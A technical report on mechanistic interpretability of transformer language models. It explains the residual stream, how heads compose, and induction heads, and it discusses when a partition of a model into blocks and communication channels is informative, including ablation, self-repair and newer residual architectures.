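# Dividing a Transformer Language Model into Local Blocks and Communication Channels

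## The components of a transformer and the paths between them

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. Most current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Training sets the network's millions or billions of weights, and nobody chooses what any single weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to establish how a trained network computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, names two properties that make transformers good subjects for this research. They consist of distinct parts, and these parts communicate by adding to a common vector.

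Those properties suggest that an analyst can make the problem smaller by dividing the model into groups of parts that each do a local job, then tracing what passes between the groups. This requires some knowledge of what each of the smallest parts can read and write, and where its output can go.

### The residual stream

Each token position in the text has its own vector of *d* numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, *d* is 768. The vector starts as a representation of the token itself. The model's components then read it, one after another, and add their outputs to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

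A component is an attention head or an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). When an analyst works at the scale of single neurons, each neuron in an MLP also counts as a component. A layer consists of several attention heads in parallel followed by one MLP. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Many papers call such a layer a "block", but in this report a block is a group of components that an analyst treats as one unit.

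Because components only ever add, the vector at position *i* is a sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the input to any given component as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c\ \text{earlier}} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here emb(*t<sub>i</sub>*) is the embedding of the token at position *i*, a vector that the model looks up in a table, pos(*i*) is a vector for the position itself, and Δ<sub>*c*</sub>(*i*) is the vector that component *c* has added at that position. GPT-2 has the position term, but models with rotary embeddings, such as the Pythia family, introduce position in the attention calculation instead. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

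Much of the work on transformers starts from this sum because it is exact, so an analyst can split any component's input into contributions from known sources with nothing left over. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) drew out several consequences in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing of its own and works only as a communication channel. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum until a later component adds its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, clearing space for other signals. The 768 coordinates have no special standing, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Analysts therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream rather than meaningful coordinates.

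The model normalises the residual stream vector just before a component reads it. Elhage and colleagues showed that most of this operation folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a division by the vector's overall spread, which differs from input to input. This division does not change the directions that a component reads, but it changes how strongly each signal arrives, so the importance of two paths that run through different layers is hard to compare.

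### What a head and a neuron read and write

An attention head works in two steps, and separate matrices govern them. At position *i* the head computes a set of attention weights *A<sub>ij</sub>* over position *i* and all the positions *j* before it. The weights sum to one. The head then takes information from each position in proportion to its weight and adds the result to the stream at *i*:

$$\Delta_h(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

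The matrix *W<sub>V</sub>* reduces the stream vector at *j* to a "value" vector, 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small, and *W<sub>O</sub>* expands it back to 768. Their product, the OV matrix *W<sub>OV</sub>* = *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>*, determines what the head writes if it attends to a given position.

Another pair of matrices determines where it attends. The head computes a query *W<sub>Q</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* from its own position and a key *W<sub>K</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* from each candidate position, and scores the match by their dot product:

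$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

After a fixed rescaling, a softmax turns these scores into the weights *A<sub>ij</sub>*. The product *W<sub>QK</sub>* is the QK matrix. Notation varies between papers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses row vectors, so its OV matrix is *W<sub>V</sub>W<sub>O</sub>*, the same object with the factors in the opposite order.

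Both products are 768 × 768 matrices in GPT-2 small, but each passes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck. A head therefore writes into a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and each of its three inputs (query, key and value) is sensitive to at most 64. Because these subspaces are so narrow, two heads can easily write into ones that do not overlap, which makes the idea of separate channels plausible.

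An MLP neuron is simpler. It has one read vector *r* and one write vector *w*, and at position *i* it adds

$$\Delta_m(i) = g(r^\top x_i)\, w$$

where *g* is a fixed nonlinear function. The neuron measures how much of the direction *r* the stream contains and, depending on the answer, adds more or less of *w*. It always writes along the same line. The output of a whole MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' outputs, of which GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. Newer designs complicate the picture somewhat. In the gated MLPs of Llama 3 each neuron has two read vectors, whose results the model multiplies, and in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 only some of the neurons run for any one token.

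The neuron's formula involves only position *i*, so attention has to carry information from one position to another. The residual stream carries it from earlier to later layers at the same position. Suppose that something about the third word of a sentence affects the prediction after the ninth. Neurons at position three can process that information, but attention heads have to move it to position nine, either directly or through a position in between. Every later component at position nine can then read it from the residual stream. Information moves between positions only forward through the text, because a head cannot attend to later tokens.

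### How one head feeds another

Writing and reading are both linear, apart from the normalisation. Multiplying the write matrix of an earlier component by the read matrix of a later one therefore gives the direct connection between them, even if ten layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The coupling coefficient, which is based on them, measures how well the output directions of the earlier component match the input directions of the later one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

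A head has three inputs, so an earlier head can feed a later one in three ways:

- In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and with it the kind of position that the later head attends to.
- In key composition, the output changes the keys, and with them which positions match a given query.
- In value composition, the output becomes part of what the later head copies.

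Two heads linked by value composition behave like a single "virtual" head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, because moving information from one place to a second and then to a third amounts to moving it from the first to the third. Query and key composition do not reduce to a single head in this way. They let the model attend to a position because of something that an earlier head has computed about it, which no single head could do. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads made little difference to the predictions of the small two-layer model they analyzed, but suspected that they would matter more in larger models.

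### A partition of the model

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) represents a trained transformer as a directed acyclic graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one to another wherever the output of the first can reach the input of the second through the residual stream. The graph is very dense. Components add their outputs to a common stream, so any component can influence any later one, and edges join distant layers as well as neighbouring ones (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). In GPT-2 small, the 144 attention heads alone form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and the earlier head can feed into the later head's query, key or value.

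Wang sorts the heads of GPT-2 into groups on the basis of such a graph. Joining the graph to the grouping gives a definition of a partition, which consists of:

1. a set of units *V* and a set of edges *E*, with (*u*, *v*) in *E* whenever the output of *u* can reach the input of *v*;
2. a map π from *V* to {1, …, *k*}, which places every unit in exactly one of *k* blocks, so that block *B<sub>a</sub>* contains the units *v* with π(*v*) = *a*;
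3. for each ordered pair of different blocks, the crossing edges *E<sub>ab</sub>* = {(*u*, *v*) ∈ *E* : π(*u*) = *a*, π(*v*) = *b*}, together with the residual-stream directions along which those edges carry a signal. These directions are the channel from *B<sub>a</sub>* to *B<sub>b</sub>*.

The last item mentions directions because an edge in the graph means only that a path exists. If *W<sub>u</sub>* is the writer's output matrix and *R<sub>v</sub>* is the reader's input matrix, the reader receives the writer's output only through the product *R<sub>v</sub>W<sub>u</sub>*. When this product is zero, nothing passes directly from the writer to the reader, even if the graph has an edge between them.

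The definition allows the units to be heads, neurons, whole MLP layers or learned directions. The map assigns each component to the same block at all token positions, although the signals that the component sends and receives differ at every position. A block may contain components from many layers, so the graph of blocks can have cycles even though the graph of components has none. For example, block 1 may write to block 2 in the third layer and read block 2's output in the eighth. A partition differs from a circuit, the subgraph that accounts for one behaviour on one kind of input, because it assigns every unit to a block, whether or not the unit matters for a particular behaviour.

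Dividing a model into blocks is meant to let an analyst who knows every signal entering and leaving a block study what it computes without considering the rest of the model. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a language model of 6.9 million weights in which this holds by construction. One part of the model reads records of who holds which object, another reads records of where each person is, and the parts exchange information only through a shared message. He and Wu prove that when the message is set to zero, the answer depends only on the question and the records of the part that answers. For example, the part with the location records answers "Where is the football?", but without the message it lacks the name of the person holding the ball and can only guess from its own records.

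Ordinary transformers come with no such proof. He and Wu note that in a large pretrained model, intervening on one candidate channel leaves other pathways open. This happens because the graph is densely connected. An analyst also cannot always study a block's incoming signals one at a time. Tan and colleagues show that the joint effect of changing two messages into the same component can differ from the sum of the separate effects. For small changes Δ*m*<sub>1</sub> and Δ*m*<sub>2</sub>, the difference is roughly Δ*m*<sub>1</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*Q*Δ*m*<sub>2</sub>, where *Q* holds the second derivatives of the score on the task. The simplest example is an attention score, which multiplies a query by a key, so a new signal in the key has no effect unless the query contains something that matches it.

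### Features, superposition, ablation and patching

A model's components compute with what are usually called *features*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a feature as a computational variable that the activations represent. In practice, a feature in the residual stream is a direction, and the further the stream vector extends along it, the more strongly the property it represents is present. One example is a direction along which the vector extends far whenever the preceding token was "Mrs". This working definition is convenient because a direction is easy to measure, remove or add. However, Ferrando and colleagues remark that the field has no agreed definition of a feature, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some features are not single directions.

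In superposition, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A flat plane, for instance, can hold three features at angles of 120 degrees, but a component that reads one of them also picks up minus half of each of the others. The tradeoff is much better in 768 dimensions, where a great many directions can be nearly at right angles to one another. The pressure to use superposition is strong. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a fifty-layer transformer, the MLP neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them write into that stream. Barez and colleagues nonetheless list superposition as a hypothesis about large models rather than an established fact. The main evidence is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but other work has shown that this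 can also happen in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

To find out whether a part or a signal matters, researchers intervene on the running model, and two interventions recur throughout the literature.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average. For example, an analyst might fix one head's output at its average over a large sample of text and check whether the model can still repeat an earlier phrase. The average is often safer because later components may never have received a vector of zeros in training, in which case the resulting damage may be weak evidence of the ablated component's normal role.

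Patching replaces an internal value with the value it had on another input. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which inserting an MLP layer's output from the prompt "Paris is in" into the run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Patching reveals more about which information passed through a part than ablation does, which shows that the model needs the part.

### Two heads that copy: induction

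The standard example of communication between components is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is a good guess. More generally, after the sequence A B … A, the model should predict B. Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers without MLP layers do this, which takes two attention heads in different layers.

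Suppose the text is a start token at position 0, followed by A, B, C, D and A again at positions 1 to 5. The model has to predict the token at position 6.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 2, it attends to position 1, reads the embedding of A through its OV matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position 2. That stream now contains the embedding of B and a vector that means "preceded by A". The head does the same at every other position, as the table shows.

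| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Match with the query from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | preceded by the start token | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | D | preceded by C | no |
| 5 | A | preceded by D | no |

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 5 it forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys, however, come from the marks and not from the tokens themselves. Position 1 holds the token A but the wrong mark, so it does not match. Position 2 holds the right mark, and the head attends there. The score for that match is approximately

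$$s_{5,2} \approx \mathrm{emb}(A)^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{induction}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{previous}}\, \mathrm{emb}(A)$$

which is large for any token A, provided that the product of the two matrices in the middle gives a high value when the tokens on its two sides are the same. This is key composition: the earlier head's output has entered the later head's keys.

The induction head then copies B. Its OV matrix reads the embedding of B at position 2 and raises the logit of B by adding a vector to the stream at position 5. If A has not occurred before, no mark matches, so the head attends to the start token and adds almost nothing to the stream.

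The example uses both kinds of path. Attention moves A from position 1 to position 2, and later moves B from position 2 to position 5. Between these moves, the residual stream at position 2 carries the mark from one layer to the next.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They later added a correction that two of the induction heads in their model also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. They also point out that models with position vectors in the stream have a second way to build an induction head. GPT-2 is such a model, but key composition is still clearly visible in its weights. For each of GPT-2 small's five induction heads, Wang ranked all the earlier heads by how well their outputs match that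 head's keys, and the same previous-token head, L4H11, came first every time.

The definition allows an analyst to divide this mechanism into blocks in more than one way. If the two heads are in separate blocks, the "preceded by" directions are the channel between them. One block turns tokens into marks, the other turns a token and a set of marks into a prediction, and the analyst can check each without the other. If both heads are in a single block, the marks are internal to it, and the only behavior visible from outside is that the block takes in token embeddings and raises the logit of B.

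## What must hold for the partition to be informative

Any assignment of components to groups meets the definition of a partition, even one that an analyst draws at random. An analyst learns something about the model's computation from a partition only if the model and the grouping have certain properties:

1. **Additivity.** The input to every component is the sum of all earlier outputs in one shared vector, each with the same weight.
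2. **Stable roles.** One description of what a unit does holds for every kind of input on which the analyst means to use the partition.
3. **Density.** If *s*(*u*, *v*) measures how strongly unit *u* affects unit *v*, the average of *s* over pairs in the same block is well above the average over pairs in different blocks, by more than chance would produce.
4. **Narrow channels.** The signals that pass from block *B<sub>a</sub>* to block *B<sub>b</sub>* fill *k<sub>ab</sub>* directions of the stream, and *k<sub>ab</sub>* is much smaller than *d*.
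5. **Independence under removal.** When an analyst ablates one block, every other block goes on contributing what it contributed before, except where it loses a signal that the analyst already knew it used.
6. **No unlisted routes.** If the analyst holds the signals on the listed channels from *B<sub>a</sub>* to *B<sub>b</sub>* at their usual values, no change inside *B<sub>a</sub>* reaches *B<sub>b</sub>*.

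None of these holds exactly in a trained transformer, so what matters is how badly each one fails.

### Additivity and layer normalisation

A component reads the sum in the residual stream only after the model has normalised it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

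$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{Px}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{\lVert Px \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The matrix *P* subtracts the mean. It is the same for every input and does nothing except delete one direction of the space. For a component with input matrix *W*, this gives

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,R\,x + W\beta, \qquad R = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P$$

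Folding the normalisation into the weights means computing *R* once from the weights and using it in place of *W*. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction but keeps the division.

The division by σ(*x*) is the part that stays nonlinear, because σ(*x*) depends on every contribution. Suppose the stream at some position is the sum of two orthogonal contributions with lengths 3 and 4. The sum has length 5, so the second contribution reaches the reader with relative strength 4/5. If an analyst removes the first contribution, the length falls to 4 and the second arrives with relative strength 1, a quarter stronger than before, even though its writer's output is unchanged.

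An analyst can measure how much of an effect comes from this rescaling by storing σ(*x*) from the intact run and reusing it in the ablated one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They gave GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one, and it averages about 4.5 in the intact model. As they ablated more of the heads that retrieve the name, rescaling in the final normalisation shifted the score by at most 0.21 logits. The total effect of rescaling is probably larger, because it also happens before every earlier component, and their method counts its effects there as changes in those components' outputs.

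### Models with several streams or learned mixing

Some recent architectures drop the plain sum. In hyper-connections, the stream at each position becomes *n* parallel streams, usually four, and the model learns how to combine them. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write one step as

$$x_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l\, x_l + \left(H^{\text{post}}_l\right)^{\!\top} F_l\!\left(H^{\text{pre}}_l\, x_l\right)$$

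where *x<sub>l</sub>* is now a table with one row per stream, *F<sub>l</sub>* is an attention or MLP sublayer, *H*<sup>pre</sup> combines the rows into one input vector, *H*<sup>post</sup> distributes the output over the rows, and *H*<sup>res</sup> mixes the rows with one another. The model computes part of each of these matrices from the current contents of the streams, so they differ from token to token.

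All three matrices combine whole streams and leave the coordinates inside a stream alone. Multiplying them out along the path from a writer *u* to a reader *v* therefore yields a single number:

$$c_{uv}(x) = H^{\text{pre}}_v \left(\prod H^{\text{res}}\right)\left(H^{\text{post}}_u\right)^{\!\top}$$

The reader *v* receives *c<sub>uv</sub>*(*x*)Δ<sub>*u*</sub> instead of the Δ<sub>*u*</sub> it would receive in an ordinary transformer. The directions in which *u* writes are unchanged, so an analyst can still compare them with the directions that *v* reads. But the strength of the connection varies with the input, and is close to zero if *u* writes to streams that *v* reads only weakly.

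Without further constraints, these numbers can become extreme. Xie and colleagues trained a model of 27 billion weights in which the accumulated mixing matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000. To prevent this, they require *H*<sup>res</sup> to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to one, so that mixing preserves a signal's average over the streams.

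Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-weight model of this constrained kind and tested what its four streams carry. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions disappeared. For one pair, restoring either stream undid 75 to 81 per cent of the damage. For another, restoring one stream undid 82 per cent and restoring the other undid 67. The streams so hold much of the same information, and an analyst who cuts a channel in one stream may see little effect because a copy survives in another. Peng and colleagues held the mixing matrices fixed during the test, so their figures don't include the effects of any change in the mixing.

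A second design, Attention Residuals, which the Kimi team introduced in 2026, replaces the sum with a weighted average. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the input to layer *l* is

$$a_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{l,i}\,\delta_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} \propto \exp\!\left(q_l^\top\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\delta_i)\right)$$

where δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the output of an earlier layer, *q<sub>l</sub>* is a learned vector and the weights α sum to one. Each output again keeps its direction and gains a variable strength. But the strengths now compete, since a larger weight for one output leaves less for the rest. In deep layers the competition may be weak: Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found the weights there close to uniform, with a maximum of about 0.2. They attribute this to the layers averaging over accumulated states, which resemble one another, and propose averaging over each layer's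 own change instead.

The α values may not show which components read from which, so the analyst has to test them by intervening on the model. As a control, *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) wraps an ordinary transformer in a fixed rule that favours recent layers. The wrapped model also has routing weights, but they only reproduce the rule. In a model trained with Attention Residuals from the start, masking groups of sources did reveal three localised effects.

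Some recent language models use these designs. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes four streams with token-dependent mixing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a version of Attention Residuals that adds outputs with equal weight within each run of four layers and applies learned weights between runs. For such models, an analyst can still read possible channels from the weights but has to measure their strengths on actual text.

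### Stable roles

For the partition to be informative, a unit's role must stay the same across inputs. A neuron with read vector *r* and write vector *w* applies the same formula to every input, but the meaning of the quantity it reads and the effect of the vector it writes can change. The standard example is a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to French text on some inputs and to closing brackets on others, a partition that fits the first use may be wrong for the second. An analyst can check for this by deriving the partition separately from different kinds of text, such as news articles and computer code, and comparing the results.

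The stability of a component's role across prompts also depends on how the analyst describes it. GPT-2 small contains a head that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. That token may be "Mary" on one prompt and "Paris" on another, so describing the head's role in terms of the current prediction is more stable than naming particular words.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a subtler case in four models of seven to nine billion weights, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carry slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They weakened the core's signal step by step, and finally reversed it, while measuring the contribution of neurons in later layers. The contribution of one neuron near the end of Mistral-7B went from −1.5, opposing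 the correct verdict, to +3.2, supporting it. An analyst who records only the neuron's effect on the answer would give it opposite roles in the two conditions. Recording how that effect depends on the core would give one description that covers both.

### Near-decomposability

The economist Herbert Simon described the density assumption in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) and called it near-decomposability. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are insulated well but imperfectly, and each room contains cubicles with thin walls. If the temperature starts out different everywhere, the cubicles within a room soon reach a common temperature, while the rooms take days to even out. During the first hours, one can predict the temperatures in a room while ignoring the other rooms. Over the following days the other rooms matter, but only through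 their average temperatures.

Simon and Albert Ando had put this into mathematical form the year before. If *x* lists the temperatures, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (D + \varepsilon C)\,x$$

where *D* contains only interactions within rooms, *C* only interactions between them, and ε is small. A system is nearly decomposable when it has an ordering of its variables that puts its interactions into this form.

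An analyst of a language model would like both of Simon's consequences to hold, so that they could study one block alone and summarise the others by a few numbers. The matrix form carries over to transformers, with the strengths *s*(*u*, *v*) as entries, but the argument from time does not. The cubicles reach a common temperature because heat passes back and forth between them many times, whereas each component of a transformer runs once per token position, so nothing has time to settle. Weak coupling between blocks therefore does not by itself guarantee that a few averages summarise a block, and that guarantee has to come from the separate assumption that channels are narrow.

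To check density, an analyst computes *s* for all pairs and compares the two averages with those from random groupings with the same block sizes. Each random block should also have the same number of heads from each layer as the corresponding real block, because heads in the same layer never feed one another, so any grouping by layer would have sparse blocks.

Units that broadcast widely are the most obvious threat to the assumption, because such a unit and its many readers either form one large block or produce many edges between blocks. In the models of Ahmad and colleagues, 68 of the 81 directions that the core neurons could reach responded reliably to the core. These directions were considered only because they promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, so the count does not show how densely the model as a whole is connected.

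### Narrow channels, scarce channels and scarce modules

A single head in GPT-2 small can write into only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, but twelve heads together can write into all of them, and so can one MLP layer. A model can also widen a connection between two positions by giving a second head the same attention pattern, which Elhage and colleagues report that models sometimes do. They also found that token embeddings and the unembedding use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions in larger models, which leaves most of the stream free for other information. So if the channels between larger blocks are narrow, that must be a result of training.

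John Wentworth's *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (2023) contrasts two kinds of system. Twelve people who share a tiny house know everything about one another and struggle to find privacy. Modules are scarce in this system because communication is easy and separation is hard. A few hundred trappers scattered over Montana are separate by default, and sending any message takes effort, so channels are scarce.

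Wentworth hypothesizes that neural networks start training in the second condition, because a network with random weights loses nearly all information about its input. Training must adjust every piece of a path before it can carry a signal, so longer paths need more adjustment. Long channels would therefore form only where they reduce the training loss, and would carry as little as possible. They reduce the loss only where distant parts of the data share information, as a name early in a story and a pronoun much later do. Wentworth concludes that the information a network passes over long distances should match the information that links distant parts of the world.

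He calls the argument an intuitive story and does not defend the hypothesis about random networks. He also points out a loophole, that two channels may depend on the same weights, so training that strengthens a useful channel also strengthens a useless one. The residual stream is a further complication because it carries signals past the layers in between, which therefore need not learn to relay them. Training must still produce components that write and read the signal and, if the signal travels between positions, an attention head that moves it.

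Readers of the post disputed the starting hypothesis. Erik Jenner gave the counterexample of a network with random weights and layers of equal width. A random square matrix is invertible with probability one, so if the activation function is also invertible, the network loses no information and its input can be recovered exactly from its output. Jenner suggested that a random network passes information on in a form that later parts cannot easily use, and that mutual information, the measure behind Wentworth's claim, misses this. Wentworth replied that this was probably right. He thought mutual information might still work if one treated the weights as unknown, but he saw no practical way to compute it.

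A commenter called MadHatter argued that an untrained transformer is a case of scarce modules. Its attention is nearly uniform, so each head writes a randomly transformed average of all the previous positions, and shifting the vector at one position slightly changes everything downstream. Wentworth answered that what matters is whether many different shifts produce nearly the same few responses, not how large the response to one shift is. This can be checked with the Jacobian *J*, the matrix of derivatives of a late stream vector with respect to an early one. Its singular values measure how strongly *J* passes on each of a set of independent directions. If a few are large and the rest are near zero, there are few channels, even if those channels touch many components.

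MadHatter then computed the singular values of the Jacobian from the first residual stream vector to the last, once with both vectors at the same token near the end of a 1,024-token text and once with them two tokens apart. Many singular values were close to zero, but many others were not far below the largest. MadHatter withdrew the claim that the matrix has essentially full rank but maintained that its rank is not tiny. The same-token case is weaker evidence about channels, because the residual stream copies its own contents forward, which contributes equally to all directions. The better evidence therefore comes from one pair of nearby tokens in one text, and MadHatter acknowledged that an answer would need many examples.

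The two could settle the matter by computing an effective number of channels,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4}$$

where the *s<sub>i</sub>* are the singular values of *J*. It equals *k* when *k* of them are equal and the others are zero. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts a low value between distant positions before any training, followed by the growth of a few channels. MadHatter's account predicts a high value that training reduces. The Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, would allow the comparison, and the coupling between weights at initialisation and during training is a cheaper quantity that bears on it.

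However, a partition divides a trained model, and Wentworth and MadHatter disagree less about trained models than their exchange suggests. MadHatter wrote that anything one could say about sparse channels seems truer of a trained transformer than of an untrained one. So trained models could have narrow channels even if Wentworth's argument is wrong about where those channels come from.

### What happens when a block is removed

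Researchers found in 2023 that when they ablated an attention layer, later layers partly compensated for the loss. They named this self-repair the Hydra effect, and something similar happens when single heads are ablated. Because of self-repair, removing a very important block can cause little damage, so the damage from ablation is an unreliable measure of a block's importance.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for ablated ones in GPT-2 small, on the same task of completing a sentence with the right name. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

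Backups are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that when a backup has no effect in the intact model, it can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component using any score that considers that model's units one at a time. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. A ranking of this kind placed a true backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. Reusing the normalisation factors from the intact run raised the figure to 98 per cent, and the backups' effects still grew about 80 per cent as much. Rescaling therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the compensation in this circuit.

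For a partition, it matters whether the compensation follows known channels. Gupta and colleagues separate its sources with an exact identity:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

*D* is the removed heads' direct contribution to the score, and *H* is the actual drop in the score. *R* comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and have less to suppress after the ablation. *B* is the net change in all other components, and *N* comes from the final normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, *R* was 0.32 logits and *B* was 0.51, out of a total of 0.97. *R* is harmless if the analyst has listed a channel from the retrieving heads to the suppressing ones, since a weaker signal on that channel predicts weaker suppression.

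Whether *B* is equally predictable is in dispute. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that wake up when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing wakes up. In their experiments, the contribution of a later neuron or other direction *r* to the verdict follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

where λ is the strength of the core's signal, from 1 in the intact model through 0 to −1 when fully reversed. If γ<sub>*r*</sub> is negative, the unit opposes the core all the time, and ablation merely releases that opposition. Of the 68 responsive directions, 52 were of this kind. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well, and how closely the core's write vector matched a unit's read weights anticipated the size of γ<sub>*r*</sub>. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they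 audited.

The straight line is good evidence that backups do not switch on at a threshold, at least for true-or-false verdicts. It also describes the name-completion task better than the word "dormant" does, since the eight backup heads were already contributing 0.57 logits before anything was removed. On GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line with a negative slope. The other three did not, so the pattern may not hold generally. If it does, compensation is ordinary communication with a negative sign, and a map of channels that includes such couplings would predict much of it.

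Model size also affects how much a model compensates for an ablation. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-weight model restored slightly more than the full amount, but in the 12-billion-weight model about 0.38 logits of damage remained. The suppressing heads explain part of the difference. They subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model has less suppression to release. Coarser rounding of the heads' weights and pruning produced the same trend. On this task, the larger models come closer to independence under removal, so results on GPT-2 small may exaggerate the problem.

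### Unlisted routes

To check for unlisted routes, an analyst runs the model on one input, stores the signals on the listed channels from *B<sub>a</sub>* to *B<sub>b</sub>*, and holds them at those values while changing the output of *B<sub>a</sub>*. Any change that still appears in the input to *B<sub>b</sub>* arrived by an unlisted route. A test with two routes, which can distinguish a block that computes from one that only relays, builds on the same idea. He and Wu's small model passes such a check because they designed it to pass, but in pretrained models other pathways usually remain.

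Some of these run through a third block, or through a different token position and back. Others involve no matching directions. A writer whose output is orthogonal to everything a reader reads still changes σ(*x*), which rescales every other signal the reader receives. In a model with hyper-connections, it can also change the mixing matrices, which depend on the contents of all the streams. Listing more channels will not remove routes of this sort. An analyst can measure how much of the block's effect passes through the normalisation factors and mixing matrices by holding them at their stored values. The analyst can also report as leakage the share of the effect that remains when every listed channel is fixed.

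## Choosing the units of the partition

The definition of a partition doesn't specify its units, which can be as large as a third of the model or as small as a fragment of one weight matrix. If one unit does two jobs that belong in different blocks, no grouping of whole units can separate those jobs. If several units share one job, an analyst who ablates them one at a time may conclude that none of them matters. Smaller units make the first problem rarer, but there are far more of them, and the smallest take a lot of computation to find.

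### Runs of layers

The coarsest unit is a run of consecutive layers, such as the fifth to the eighth of a twelve-layer model. Mathematically, it is a function that takes in the stream vectors at every token position before layer *a* and returns the vectors after layer *b*. If *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*l*)</sup> is the stream vector at position *i* after layer *l*, the run adds

$$\Delta_{a:b}(i) = x_i^{(b)} - x_i^{(a-1)}$$

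which is the sum of the outputs of all its components. An analyst obtains this with one pass of the model and a subtraction.

Runs of layers exactly meet one condition for an informative partition, which is that blocks affect each other only through the listed channels. In an ordinary transformer, earlier layers affect later ones only through the stream vectors at the boundary, so fixing those vectors at every position blocks all of these effects. In models with Attention Residuals, the analyst would instead have to fix every earlier output separately. Signals pass between runs in only one direction, so the graph of blocks has no cycles.

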